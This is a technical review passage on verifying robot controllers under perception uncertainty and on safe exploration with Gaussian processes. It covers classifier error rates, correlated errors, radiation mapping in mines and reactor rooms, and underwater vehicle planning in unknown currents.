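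For requirements without a deadline, such as ¬hazard U goal, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy meets the requirement with at least a given probability. PRISM therefore solves the problem for a finite set of beliefs and returns lower and upper bounds on the probability. If the bounds are too far apart, the engineer can add beliefs and run it again. Other methods limit how much the policy can remember, which makes the search easier but may rule out the best policy.

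### Measuring a classifier's errors

All of this requires error rates. Engineers can't derive them from sensor physics for a neural network that interprets camera images, so they measure them on test data. A table called a *confusion matrix* records how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities P(y | s).

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives such counts for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. On 11,108 images, it classified the heading correctly 70% of the time. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network was right in 67.5% of images and reported a turn to one particular side in 30.4%. It recognised real turns to that side 95.7% of the time. A controller acting on these readings would tend to steer the aircraft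 off a straight course, which cannot be seen from the overall accuracy.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses confusion matrices to design the controller as well as to check it. Its method, DeepDECS, starts with a Markov model that assumes perfect perception, adds the classifier's error probabilities, and searches for controllers that still meet the requirements. Calinescu and colleagues considered using a POMDP, but the available model checkers could not synthesise policies for their combination of requirements.

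The first application is a mobile robot travelling between waypoints. At each waypoint there is an 80% chance that another moving agent is nearby, and if so, a 25% chance that the two are on a collision course. A neural network predicts whether they are, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing the journey without a collision, and should also be quick.

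DeepDECS can also run checks on each prediction while the robot operates. One check asks whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8, after an adjustment that brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. Another asks whether the answer would stay the same if the input changed slightly. On 49,000 simulated test cases, the confidence check separated good predictions from bad ones:

| Confidence check | Cases | Collision courses recognised | Safe encounters recognised |
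|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28,843 | 93% | 95% |
| Failed | 20,157 | 89% | 50% |
| All | 49,000 | 91% | 78% |

If the chance of a collision course is 25% before the belief update, a "safe" prediction that passes the check lowers it to 1.8%, while one that fails the check lowers it only to 9.6%. The controller can therefore go in the first case and wait for another look in the second.

The second application is a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using eye movements, heart rate, skin response and data from the car. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, sound and vibration alerts. It must keep the accumulated risk and the nuisance to the driver below set limits over 45 minutes. The data came from a study of people in a driving simulator.

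Calinescu and colleagues compared these controllers with ones designed on the assumption that the network is always right. For the robot, that assumption overstated the danger, because by the error rates above, the network classifies about 39% of encounters as collision courses when the true figure is 25%. Only two of the controllers designed this way were expected to meet the 0.9 requirement. In the driving application, none were expected to stay within the limits, although DeepDECS found controllers that did. If the network had mostly missed hazards, the same assumption would have made the system look safer than it was.

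Adding a check improved the trade-offs in both applications, and adding a second brought a smaller gain. Calinescu and colleagues prove that an extra check can never make the best available controller worse, because the synthesis can produce a controller that ignores a useless check or reverses the result of one that is reliably wrong. But the proof assumes that the measured probabilities are exact. Each extra check splits the test data into twice as many tables, so every entry is based on fewer cases.

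Synthesis took less than an hour on a laptop for the robot and five hours on a small cluster for the car. The checks added between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds to each prediction. All the evaluation was in simulation, and the guarantee depends on the test data being representative of what the system will encounter. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer and then used in snow, where the data would not be representative.

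### When errors repeat

The 0.03% chance of an obstacle after two "clear" readings assumes that the errors in the two readings are independent. If whatever hid the obstacle from the first reading also hides it from the second, the chance stays at 0.56%. For a robot that drives through 1,000 doorways after two "clear" readings at each, the expected number of collisions is 0.3 in the first case and 5.6 in the second.

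Real errors usually fall in between, because they share a cause. Suppose 90% of doorways are bright and 10% are dark, and the detector misses 1% of obstacles in bright doorways and 41% in dark ones. The overall miss rate is still 5%.

| Relation between the two errors | Chance of an obstacle after two "clear" readings |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% |
| Both depend on the lighting | 0.20% |
| Fully correlated | 0.56% |

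In the dark doorways alone, the chance is 1.9%, more than sixty times the figure under independence.

An engineer can test for this by running the detector on each obstacle twice and measuring how often a second miss follows a first. The rate would be 5% for independent errors, 34% in the lighting example and 100% for fully correlated errors. The overall miss rate is the same in all three cases, so an engineer cannot distinguish them using a confusion matrix built from single readings.

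The robot model of Calinescu and colleagues assumes that each look is independent of the last. Whenever the robot waits and looks again, the model redraws both the classification error and whether the agents are on a collision course. That is plausible if the other agent has moved during the pause, but much less so for a parked vehicle that the network fails to recognise, or for consecutive frames from one camera. Position errors also tend to persist, since a robot whose map is half a metre out will still be half a metre out at the next reading.

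The standard POMDP belief update treats sensor errors as independent once the state is known, so a POMDP does not by itself account for errors with a shared cause. The solution is to include that cause in the state. If the state records whether a doorway is dark or lit, the model can use a separate miss rate for dark doorways, and repeated misses there are no longer improbable under the model. Adding this variable doubles the number of states, and the method works only for causes that someone has thought of.

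### When the place changes

Watson and colleagues split the TaxiNet test images into bright and dark sets and built a separate model for each. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They then computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 time steps, assuming that it starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. This was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A model built from the pooled images gave 30.7%, which overstates the risk about tenfold in bright light and understates it by nearly half in the dark.

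The pooled model wrongly averages error rates from different conditions and picks the lighting at random again at every step, although real darkness lasts. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for when the order of conditions is unknown. If the risk in each stretch is at most ε whatever the condition, and each stretch leaves the aircraft in a state where that limit still applies, the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

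Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, tested a DeepDECS-style robot in surroundings that no longer resembled its training data. The robot's network missed 10 of 210 collision courses before the surroundings changed and 1,200 of 1,300 afterwards. After the change, a collision course was slightly more likely when the network predicted "safe" (27%) than overall (25%). With the same controller, the computed probability of a collision-free move fell from 93.51% to 78.78%.

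These two figures also contain an error. In the PRISM code that Calinescu and colleagues print for their robot, the marker for "on a collision course" keeps its old value if the robot waits, looks again and finds the other agent gone, so the model counts a collision with an agent that is no longer there. Applying the same rule to Fan and Lin's error rates reproduces both of their probabilities exactly. Without the error, the probability would drop from 98.7% to 79.1%, so the shift lowered it by more than the published figures suggest.

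In simulations of about 150,000 moves, the unmodified robot was safe 78.6% of the time when inputs came from the whole range of possible encounters. A robot that guessed at random was safe 81.2% of the time, partly because it waited more, taking 14.3 seconds per move instead of 11.8. Retraining the network and recomputing the controller during operation raised safety to 90.5%. The test was severe because Fan and Lin deliberately trained the original network on a tiny part of the input range.

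Measured error rates are only estimates, even when the robot operates in the same place where they were measured. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each rate with a range and verify the resulting interval MDP. They group test images by distance to the obstacle and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each group. They then widen each interval, because the detection rate also changes with distance within a group. Groups that cover a smaller range of distances need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with.

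They tried this on an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA, using the object detector YOLO11. In 500 runs from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times. The ranges their method computed contained the observed safety rate at every group width they tried, while models with a single number for each detection rate never did. However, the confidence intervals are calculated as if every image were an independent trial. The 181,000 images came from 500 approaches to the same parked car, about 360 per approach, so they probably carry much less information than 181,000 independent images would.

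Peper and colleagues use ranges of error rates to check whether a safety guarantee carries over to a new place. They first verify that the system is safe with at least a certain probability for every error rate in the range. They then collect data in the new place and calculate how likely the error rates there are to fall inside the range. The result combines both probabilities, as in "with 79% confidence, the robot is safe with probability at least 0.95".

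For example, suppose a guarantee holds for any miss rate up to 8%, and the detector misses 2 of 50 obstacles in a new building. The measured rate is 4%, half the limit. But if every miss rate was equally likely beforehand, there is only a 79% chance that the true rate is below 8%. Covering a wider range of miss rates would raise this confidence but lower the guaranteed level of safety. Peper and colleagues evaluated the method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images. The method needs readings from the new environment with known correct answers, and a robot entering an unmapped mine has none until it is inside.

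## Exploring mines and reactor rooms with unmapped radiation

A robot surveying a contaminated building has to find the radiation without entering areas where the level is too high, but it can usually measure the level only where it stands. In *safe exploration*, the robot may enter a place only if it predicts that the place is safe and that it can get back.

A robot can predict radiation levels in places it hasn't measured because radiation usually changes gradually with distance. A low reading in one spot is good evidence of a low level half a metre away, but weak evidence about the level five metres away. The robot starts somewhere known to be safe and works outwards, using each reading to decide where it may go next.

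### SafeMDP

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause turned this idea into an algorithm, SafeMDP, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. The robot keeps a set of places it may visit. A new place joins the set if it passes three tests:

1. Its predicted safety value meets the threshold, even after allowing for the error in the prediction.
2. The robot can reach it in one step from the current set.
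3. A path leads from it back to the current set, through places that also pass the first test.

The simulated rover that got stuck in the first section was following a rule without the third test.

For the first test the robot needs a prediction and a margin of error, and a Gaussian process provides both. It treats the unknown quantity at every place as a normally distributed random variable and assumes that nearby places have similar values. The engineer expresses this assumption as a *kernel*, which gives the covariance between two places. A common choice for places a distance d apart is

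k(d) = α · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here α is the variance before the robot takes any readings. The *lengthscale* ℓ sets how far the similarity extends. Suppose the robot's sensor has noise with variance σ², and it takes one reading that is z units above the value expected beforehand. At distance d from the reading, the prediction rises by z · k(d) / (α + σ²), and its variance drops to α − k(d)² / (α + σ²). With many readings, matrices replace the single numbers. The variance is small close to a reading and returns to α far away.

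SafeMDP takes an interval of √β standard deviations on either side of each prediction and counts a place as safe if the worse end of the interval meets the threshold. It then identifies candidates, which are safe places where a good reading could add others to the safe set. The robot follows the shortest safe path to the most uncertain candidate, takes a reading and repeats the process until the remaining intervals are narrow enough.

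Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe place during the whole run and eventually finds the entire area it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the starting set is safe, the robot always moves as commanded, the sensor noise is bounded, and the safety value varies as smoothly as the engineer has assumed. It also requires a very large β:

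β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

B measures how rough the unknown function may be, t is the number of readings, and γ is the most information that t readings could provide. If δ were 5%, B were zero and γ were only 1, the first interval would already extend 90 standard deviations each way, so wide that a robot relying on it to judge safety would hardly move.

In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues therefore fixed β at 2, which gives an interval of 1.4 standard deviations each way. They say this aims for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. A place that only just passes has about a 92% chance of meeting the threshold. They also left a margin for error by setting the slope limit at 25 degrees for a rover that can climb 30. On terrain built from satellite images of Mars, the simulated rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting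 an unsafe move. This is evidence for the relaxed version of the algorithm, which the theorem does not cover.

### Radiation on a log scale

SafeMDP assumes that the robot always reaches its intended location, and considers only targets next to the explored area. Stephens, Budd and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Planning under uncertainty for safe robot exploration using Gaussian process prediction*. They also adapted the Gaussian process to radiation by using it to predict the logarithm of the radiation level.

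One reason to model the logarithm of radiation is that levels vary widely. Radiation from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so a source that gives 1,000 units at one metre gives 10 units at ten metres and 100,000 at ten centimetres. An ordinary Gaussian process fitted to the raw levels treats variations as similar in size everywhere and assigns some probability to negative radiation, which is impossible. The natural logarithms of the three levels are 6.9, 2.3 and 11.5, a much narrower range, and any predicted logarithm corresponds to a positive level.

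The other reason is sensor noise. A radiation detector counts separate events, and a count that averages λ has a standard deviation of √λ, so the absolute error grows with the radiation level. A Gaussian process has a simple exact solution only if the noise is the same everywhere. Manufacturers generally state a detector's accuracy as a percentage, and taking logarithms turns a percentage error into a constant one. A reading that is 3% too high has a logarithm about 0.03 too high, so the noise variance is 0.03² = 0.0009, the value Stephens and colleagues used.

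A constant percentage error is still an approximation. By the √λ rule, the error is 3% at about 1,100 counts and 10% at 100 counts. The approximation is worst where radiation is low, which is also where a misreading is least dangerous. When Stephens and colleagues repeated their simulations without the logarithm, the robot broke the safety limit significantly more often.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 units, the Gaussian process predicts 500 at the next waypoint, and the robot must have at least a 99% probability of staying below the limit. On the log scale, the prediction is ln 1,000 − ln 500 = 0.693 below the limit.

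| Standard deviation of the prediction | Gap in standard deviations | Chance of being below the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.31 | 0.9896 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 0.9997 | Enter |

The predicted level is the same in both rows, but the robot may enter only when the prediction is more certain. The cut-off is a standard deviation of 0.298. A planner that used only the predicted level would allow entry in both cases. If the robot may not enter, it can take more readings nearby and try again.

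### Turning predictions into a plan

Stephens and colleagues build these probabilities into an MDP. Each state combines a waypoint with a range of radiation levels. Two ranges, "safe" and "unsafe", are enough for a simple limit. To get the probability of each transition, they multiply the chance that the robot arrives at the waypoint by the chance that the radiation level there falls in the range.

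For example, suppose a robot heading for waypoint A arrives 90% of the time and ends up at a neighbouring waypoint B the other 10%. The Gaussian process gives A a 0.999 probability of being safe and B a 0.95 probability.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At A, safe | 0.9 × 0.999 | 0.8991 |
| At A, unsafe | 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| At B, safe | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0950 |
| At B, unsafe | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0050 |

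The chance of ending up somewhere safe is 0.9941, so the move meets a 0.99 requirement. Most of the remaining risk comes from B, which was not the robot's target. In the radiation experiments the robot always reached its target, but the same method also worked with random movement in simulated ocean currents.

The result is an ordinary MDP, which PRISM can solve as a reach-avoid problem. The MDP treats radiation levels at different waypoints as independent, although under the Gaussian process, nearby levels tend to be similar. This usually overstates the risk of a path through several waypoints, because if the first is safe, the next probably is too.

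### Choosing a goal and changing course

To choose its next goal, the robot lists the unvisited waypoints that are probably safe and whose radiation level is still uncertain. It takes the eight most uncertain and calculates two probabilities for each. The *reachability* probability is the chance of getting there without entering an unsafe state under the best policy. The *returnability* probability is the chance of then getting safely back to a waypoint it has already visited, assuming the goal itself is safe. The robot discards any goal for which either probability is below the required safety p_min, which was 0.99 in the radiation experiments. Because it checks the two separately, a goal can pass with a combined probability of only 0.98 for the journey there and back.

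The robot then scores the remaining goals:

score = variance × cost^(−γ₁) × (p_reach · p_return − p_min²)^γ₂

The variance measures how much the robot could learn, and the cost is the expected cost of the journey. The last factor rewards safety beyond the minimum and is zero for a goal that only just passes both checks. Stephens and colleagues mostly set γ₁ to 1 and γ₂ to 0.8. With those values, two possible goals might compare as follows:

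| Goal | Variance | Distance | p_reach and p_return | Safety factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.20 | 4 m | 0.995 each | 0.025 | 0.0012 |
| Far | 0.40 | 10 m | 0.999 each | 0.040 | 0.0016 |

The near goal offers more information per metre, but the robot chooses the far one because it is safer.

On the way, the robot takes a reading at each waypoint, updates the Gaussian process and recalculates its chance of reaching the goal safely. If the chance drops below p_min, it abandons the goal and chooses another. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.2, new readings might raise the prediction from 500 to 650. The chance of staying below the limit would drop from 0.9997 to 0.984, and the robot would turn away. Rechecking the current goal is much quicker than choosing a new one, because the robot only has to evaluate the policy it already has. Exploration ends when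 no waypoint meets the p_min threshold.

A POMDP planner could also account for what each future reading might reveal. Stephens and colleagues decided against using one because of the computing time. They also argue that planning far ahead is of little use when the model is inaccurate.

A second version of the algorithm works without a floor plan. The robot builds a map with a laser scanner and adds waypoints wherever the scanner detects free space. The algorithm scores each waypoint by how much unmapped space is visible from it, instead of by the variance. In a corridor, the corner at the far end may offer the best view but be too far away for the robot to be sure it is safe there, while the waypoints in between show nothing new. The algorithm therefore lets the robot choose one of these waypoints if it brings the robot closer to a useful one. Each reading along the corridor then reduces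 the uncertainty about the corner.

### Simulated reactor rooms and mines

Stephens and colleagues tested the first version in two simulated places, a 20 by 20 metre reactor room and a 35 by 28 metre section of a real mine at Corsham in Wiltshire. They generated random radiation layouts for each place and kept only those in which 40% to 90% of the area was safely reachable. They ran each setting ten times on each of 20 layouts per place, for a total of 400 runs per setting.

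The new method and SafeMDP explored about the same share of the safe area and built equally accurate radiation maps, but the new method needed as little as about a fifth of the travel. SafeMDP chooses the most uncertain target next to the explored area, however far the robot has to go to reach it. The new method accounts for the travel required and can choose goals several steps beyond the explored area.

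Safety depended heavily on the lengthscale. At 2.0 metres, the robot broke the limit in 0.5% of runs. At 2.5 metres, it did so in 3.25%. At 1.5 metres, it explored less than 20% of the safe area in almost every run. The variance formula shows why such small changes have such a large effect. With α at 1 and sensor noise of 0.0009, as in these experiments, one reading tells the robot this much about a place one metre away:

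| Lengthscale | Standard deviation one metre from a single reading | Highest predicted level the robot may enter (limit 1,000, required safety 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.60 | 248 |
| 2.0 m | 0.47 | 334 |
| 2.5 m | 0.39 | 408 |

A longer lengthscale makes the robot more confident without any new data. If the real field varies over shorter distances than the engineer assumed, that confidence is unjustified, and the robot cannot detect this from the calculated probability. The violation rates correspond to 2 and 13 runs out of 400. If all the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred, but the repeats on each layout shared the same radiation.

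The article is inconsistent about the 0.5% violation rate. The caption to the comparison with SafeMDP, which also used 400 runs and a lengthscale of 2.0 metres, reports that no run broke the limit. *Correction* (Stephens, Budd and colleagues, 2024) changed only the numbering of the figures. Both statements could be true if they refer to separate batches of runs, since a robot with a true violation rate of 0.5% would have about a 13% chance of completing 400 runs without a violation. The 0.5% rate is the safer one to rely on.

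Caution also limited how much the robot explored. In one layout, the robot had to approach a more radioactive area before rounding a corner into the rest of the map. Most runs explored about 80% of the safe area, but in some, the first few readings happened to be high, and the robot stopped after exploring less than 10%. In another layout, the robot started right beside an unsafe area and hardly moved.

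For the version without a floor plan, Stephens and colleagues compared their method with simpler rules, using 30 runs on each of six layouts. A robot that used only the predicted radiation level and ignored the prediction's uncertainty often broke the limit. One that turned back when a reading reached 30% of the limit was almost always safe but tended to explore less. Raising this threshold to 80% increased both the area explored and the number of violations. Their method explored more effectively than these rules, but it also broke the limit in some layouts, probably because the Gaussian process fitted the radiation poorly.

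### The Corsham trial

Stephens and colleagues then ran the second version in the real mine on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, fitted with a laser scanner and an onboard computer. In the run they describe in detail, Spot found a corridor blocked, turned back and headed for another unexplored area. When the readings began to rise, it tended to advance one waypoint at a time. It stopped when every useful waypoint ahead looked too dangerous.

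In three runs, Spot explored 348, 322 and 345 of about 400 accessible square metres and never broke the limit. Three runs are far too few to confirm a 99% safety figure, and all three used the same radiation layout.

The walking, mapping and planning were real, but the radiation was simulated because real sources are difficult to work with safely. Software calculated what a detector would have read at Spot's position. It found that position using a second copy of the robot's positioning system, with a map made beforehand. An error that affected both copies in the same way would not have shown up in the results.

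The simulated radiation was also smoother than real radiation is likely to be. In Stephens and colleagues' formula, the radiation level depends only on the strength of each source and the distance to it, but rock, walls and machinery also absorb gamma rays. *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (Son, Tan and Zhang, 2026) sets out the standard model, which multiplies the level by a further factor for every object between the source and the detector. If a wall blocks 90% of the radiation, the level rises tenfold when the robot moves out from behind it.

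A tenfold rise in radiation is a rise of 2.3 on the natural log scale. With a lengthscale of 2.0 metres and one reading taken a metre back, that is 4.9 standard deviations, and the Gaussian process gives it a probability of one in two million. In a building full of shielding, a rise that large could happen at any doorway. An engineer could shorten the lengthscale, but at 1.5 metres the simulated robots barely explored. A kernel that allowed for sudden changes at known walls might work better, and Stephens and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the hazard to design the kernel.

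### One decision and a whole mission

The 0.99 applies to each choice of goal, and Stephens and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the success rate of whole runs. If a robot makes 20 independent decisions, each with exactly a 0.99 chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. For 50 decisions, it is about 0.61. Without independence, the chance that all 20 decisions are safe is only guaranteed to be at least 0.80, because in the worst case the 1% risks add up.

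The simulated robots did much better than this because most of the goals they chose were well above the minimum. Even the 3.25% violation rate is within what the rule allows, since a run of only four decisions at exactly 0.99 would fail 3.9% of the time. An operator who reads "0.99" as the chance of getting the robot back is relying on the particular layouts in the simulations, not on the guarantee.

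To guarantee a probability of 0.99 over 20 independent decisions, the robot would need about 0.9995 for each one. With a standard deviation of 0.3, this lowers the highest predicted radiation level it may enter from 498 to 373. The effect is moderate here, but the engineer has to know the number of decisions in advance, and in an unmapped mine that number is unknown.

Another option is to set a risk budget for the whole mission and subtract the calculated risk of each decision. Turchetta and colleagues similarly describe each step beyond the known safe set as reducing a "probability budget". With a total budget of 1%, the robot could make about 37 decisions like the one with a standard deviation of 0.2, where the risk was under 0.03%. A single decision like the one with a standard deviation of 0.3 would exceed the whole budget. This approach lets the robot make more decisions when each has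 a low risk, but it depends just as much on the kernel being right.

### Slipping, changing hazards and total dose

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) treats random movement more strictly than Stephens and colleagues do. A robot may attempt a move only if every place it could end up is predicted to be safe and allows a safe return. In the example with waypoints A and B, the move passed at 0.9941 because the robot was unlikely to slip to B. If each place must be safe with probability 0.99, the robot must refuse the move because B's probability is only 0.95.

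The strict rule prevents a robot from accepting a bad outcome just because it is rare, but it can also rule out moves whose overall risk is small. It requires the engineer to know all possible outcomes of each action. Shinde and colleagues also adapted the method to continuous positions, but that version drops the guarantee of a safe return to keep the computation manageable. Their hardware tests used a robot arm handling unknown objects, without radiation.

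All these methods assume that a place found to be safe stays safe. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, consider hazards that change, such as the light a solar-powered rover needs near the Moon's poles. They add time to the kernel, so that old readings count for less, and require the robot to have somewhere to go that will be safe at the next step. They tested this only in simulation, and it does not cover hazards that appear suddenly, as could happen when someone moves a container in a reactor building.

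Planning around a fixed limit also does not determine how much risk a reading is worth. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) studies this by giving each cell a possible hazard and a probability that the hazard destroys the robot. It keeps the map, sensor and physical risks the same and varies how the robot weighs information against the chance of failure. An operator may prefer a fixed limit for an expensive robot, but on an urgent search, a reading from a dangerous room could be worth losing a cheap one.

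The limit may also be the wrong requirement, because radiation damage to electronics accumulates and the total dose matters as well as the level at any moment. Son and colleagues cite a test in which Spot survived 413 rem of gamma radiation, about 82 times a worker's annual limit. Suppose the limit of 1,000 units is an hourly dose rate. A robot that spends ten hours at 900 stays within the limit and receives 9,000 units, while one that crosses an area at 2,000 in a minute exceeds it and receives about 33. To limit the total, the engineer would have to add the accumulated dose to the state, like the battery level in the earlier examples.

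### Trials with real sources

Tests of robots that avoid radiation often use a substitute for it. *Zephyron* (2026), which reviews earlier systems, notes that experiments with CARMA II, a radiation-avoiding robot, used simulated sources. Groves and colleagues used radio transmitters in place of gamma sources, but radio reflections can distort the resulting map. Qureshi, Satharasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes*, had a wheeled robot map the light in a room while avoiding the brightest areas. Light is a convenient substitute for radiation, but it doesn't pass through walls as gamma rays do.

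Researchers have used real radioactive sources to test robots that search for them. In *RADRON* (Stibinger, Baca and colleagues, 2025), three small drones flew over an open area of 40 by 50 metres containing a sample of caesium-137. Each drone carried a 40-gram Compton camera, which estimates the direction a gamma ray came from. The drones shared their measurements and circled the estimated position of the source. The median error in that position was between 2.65 and 3.5 metres, and the drones could follow a source that a Spot robot carried at up to 3 metres per second. Because the cameras detect direction from a distance, the drones had less need to approach the source, but the method does not limit their radiation dose.

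Son and colleagues mounted a gamma detector on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot and hid bundles of uranium rods indoors among bricks and other clutter. A person steered the robot while software estimated the source's position from the most recent 55 readings. The first estimate took about 68 seconds, most of it spent collecting readings. The mean position error was 0.23 and 0.13 metres in two small spaces and 0.59 metres in a room of about 16 by 9 metres. A fixed 3% error does not account for the robot's body sometimes shielding the detector, or for each one-second reading mixing levels from different positions as the robot moved.

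Son and colleagues suggest that an operator could use the estimated source position to plan a safer path, although they did not design their method to avoid high radiation. The path would need its own safety margin. If the source is 0.59 metres closer than estimated, a robot meant to pass it at 2 metres would pass at 1.41 metres, where the radiation level is twice as high, so a predicted level of 500 would actually be just over 1,000.

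## Planning underwater missions in unknown currents

An unmeasured current affects where each action takes an underwater vehicle, whereas radiation can damage a robot but does not move it. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an unknown current therefore changes the transition probabilities as well as the safety of each state. Currents have a direction as well as a strength and vary with depth and tide, and a vehicle may not detect that it is drifting.

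Suppose a vehicle heads north at 1 metre per second for an hour while a current flows east at 0.2 metres per second. It ends up 3.6 kilometres north and 720 metres east of its starting point. *Dead reckoning*, which estimates position from heading, speed through the water and time, misses the eastward drift, an error of 20% of the distance travelled. Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks* (2022), put the error of a cheap vehicle without outside position fixes at about 10% to 30% of the distance travelled. They attribute it to unobserved currents and uncertainty about how the vehicle itself moves. Depth is easier to determine because a pressure sensor measures it directly.

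Expensive vehicles navigate much more accurately because they can carry a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed over the ground by bouncing sound off the seabed. *Ad hoc Acoustic Network Aided Localization for micro-AUVs* (Fenucci, Sitbon and colleagues, 2022) reports that combining the log with inertial sensors can reduce the error to about 0.1%. However, the log uses a lot of power and works only within a few hundred metres of the bottom. A vehicle can also surface for a GPS fix, but this interrupts its task and exposes it to hazards at the surface, and in deep water it drifts again on the way back down.

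Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots*, describe how one problem worsens the next. Poor sensing leads to a poor plan, the controller uses energy correcting it, and the extra manoeuvring makes the position estimate worse. They note that established control methods offer formal guarantees when engineers know the vehicle's dynamics and can rely on its sensors, but that these conditions rarely hold in the ocean.

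### Acoustic localisation

GPS signals fade almost immediately under water, but sound travels well. In acoustic localisation, the vehicle sends a ping, a node at a known position replies, and the vehicle converts the delay into a distance. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, so a round trip of 0.4 seconds means the node is 300 metres away. If the vehicle assumes a speed of sound that is 1% too high, it overestimates this distance by 3 metres. Unlike the error in dead reckoning, this error does not build up as the vehicle travels.

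Since the vehicle knows its depth, one distance places it on a circle around the node. A second distance usually leaves two possible positions, and a third determines which is correct. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for combining noisy measurements with predicted movement, corrects the dead-reckoned position whenever a reply comes in, so the replies do not have to arrive together.

A vehicle that relies on fixed nodes has to stay near them, so Fenucci and colleagues used other vehicles as reference points instead. In a 2019 sea trial in Croatia with up to six small vehicles, some stayed at the surface to take GPS fixes, and those below navigated relative to them. One vehicle with neither a Doppler log nor inertial navigation crossed a 9.5-kilometre channel. The network reduced the vehicle's navigation error from about 7% of the distance to 0.27%, or from roughly 665 metres to 26.

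### Simulated missions off Faroe, Guernsey and Norway

Stephens and colleagues applied the exploration method from their radiation experiments to a simulated vehicle in three areas of the north-west European shelf. They divided each 43.2 by 37.4 kilometre area into 24 by 18 hexagonal cells with sides of 1.2 kilometres. In one move, the vehicle dives to a fixed depth, heads for the cell two places away in one of six directions, and surfaces after a fixed time. A GPS fix then shows which cell it has reached. An ordinary MDP is therefore enough, because the vehicle's position is known whenever it has to choose a move, even though it is uncertain where the vehicle will surface.

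Cells with 10 metres of water or less are unsafe, and depth charts show them in advance. A deeper cell beside one of them is also unsafe if the current flows towards the shallow cell at more than 0.25 metres per second, because the vehicle could drift there before it dives again. The safety rule therefore depends on both the depth, which is known, and the current, which the vehicle has to discover.

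To plan a move, the vehicle needs the probability of surfacing in each nearby cell. No formula gives this, so Stephens and colleagues estimated it with a simulator. They split the eastward and northward components of the current into three ranges each, giving nine combinations. For each combination, they took 100 evenly spaced current velocities, simulated the move 20 times with each, and recorded where the vehicle surfaced. If it surfaced in the target cell in 1,400 of the 2,000 runs, for instance, the probability of that outcome in the model would be 0.7. A Gaussian process predicts both components of the current at unvisited cells, and the planner combines these predictions with the surfacing probabilities as it did for radiation.

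The vehicle can estimate the current without a current meter. If it surfaces after 38 minutes and is 690 metres east of its predicted position, the current averaged 0.3 metres per second eastwards.

### The minimum speed

Stephens and colleagues wanted the vehicle to surface in its target cell or one of that cell's six neighbours, so that each action would have at most seven outcomes. This requires a minimum speed, which follows from the grid's geometry. Let D be the side of a cell, v the vehicle's speed through the water and c the speed of the fastest possible current.

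1. The centres of adjacent cells are √3·D apart, so a move of two cells covers 2√3·D.
2. The move takes 2√3·D / v seconds.
3. In that time, the current can carry the vehicle up to c · 2√3·D / v.
4. The target cell and its neighbours together contain every point within 2D of the target's centre, so the drift must be less than 2D.
5. Cancelling 2D leaves v > √3·c.

The minimum speed does not depend on the cell size, so larger cells would not help a slow vehicle. Stephens and colleagues assumed a current of at most 0.65 metres per second along each axis, or 0.92 metres per second when it flows diagonally. The vehicle must then travel at 1.59 metres per second or faster, and they used 1.8. At that speed, a move of 4.16 kilometres takes about 38 minutes, and the vehicle drifts at most 2.12 kilometres in that time, within the limit of 2.4.

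The article prints the final condition inverted, as v > 1/(√3·c), which gives a minimum speed of 0.63 metres per second. This is clearly an error, because the formula requires less speed in a stronger current. A vehicle travelling at 0.65 metres per second would satisfy it and could drift 5.9 kilometres. The experiments are unaffected, because their speed of 1.8 metres per second also satisfies the correct condition.

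The correct condition is still demanding for a small vehicle. A vehicle travelling at 0.6 metres per second stays within one cell of its target only in currents below 0.35 metres per second. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle starts at the centre of a cell. A vehicle that surfaces near a corner can be up to 1.2 kilometres from the centre, and the margin is only 0.28 kilometres, so it would have to correct its heading for the offset before diving again.

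### What thirty safe runs are worth

The vehicle made ten runs in each area, with a required safety probability of 0.95 for each choice of goal, and never entered an unsafe cell. Norway was the hardest area, and even the best runs there identified only about 93% of the safe cells. No run reached the north-east corner, because the route passed through a narrow channel with cells of uncertain safety on both sides.

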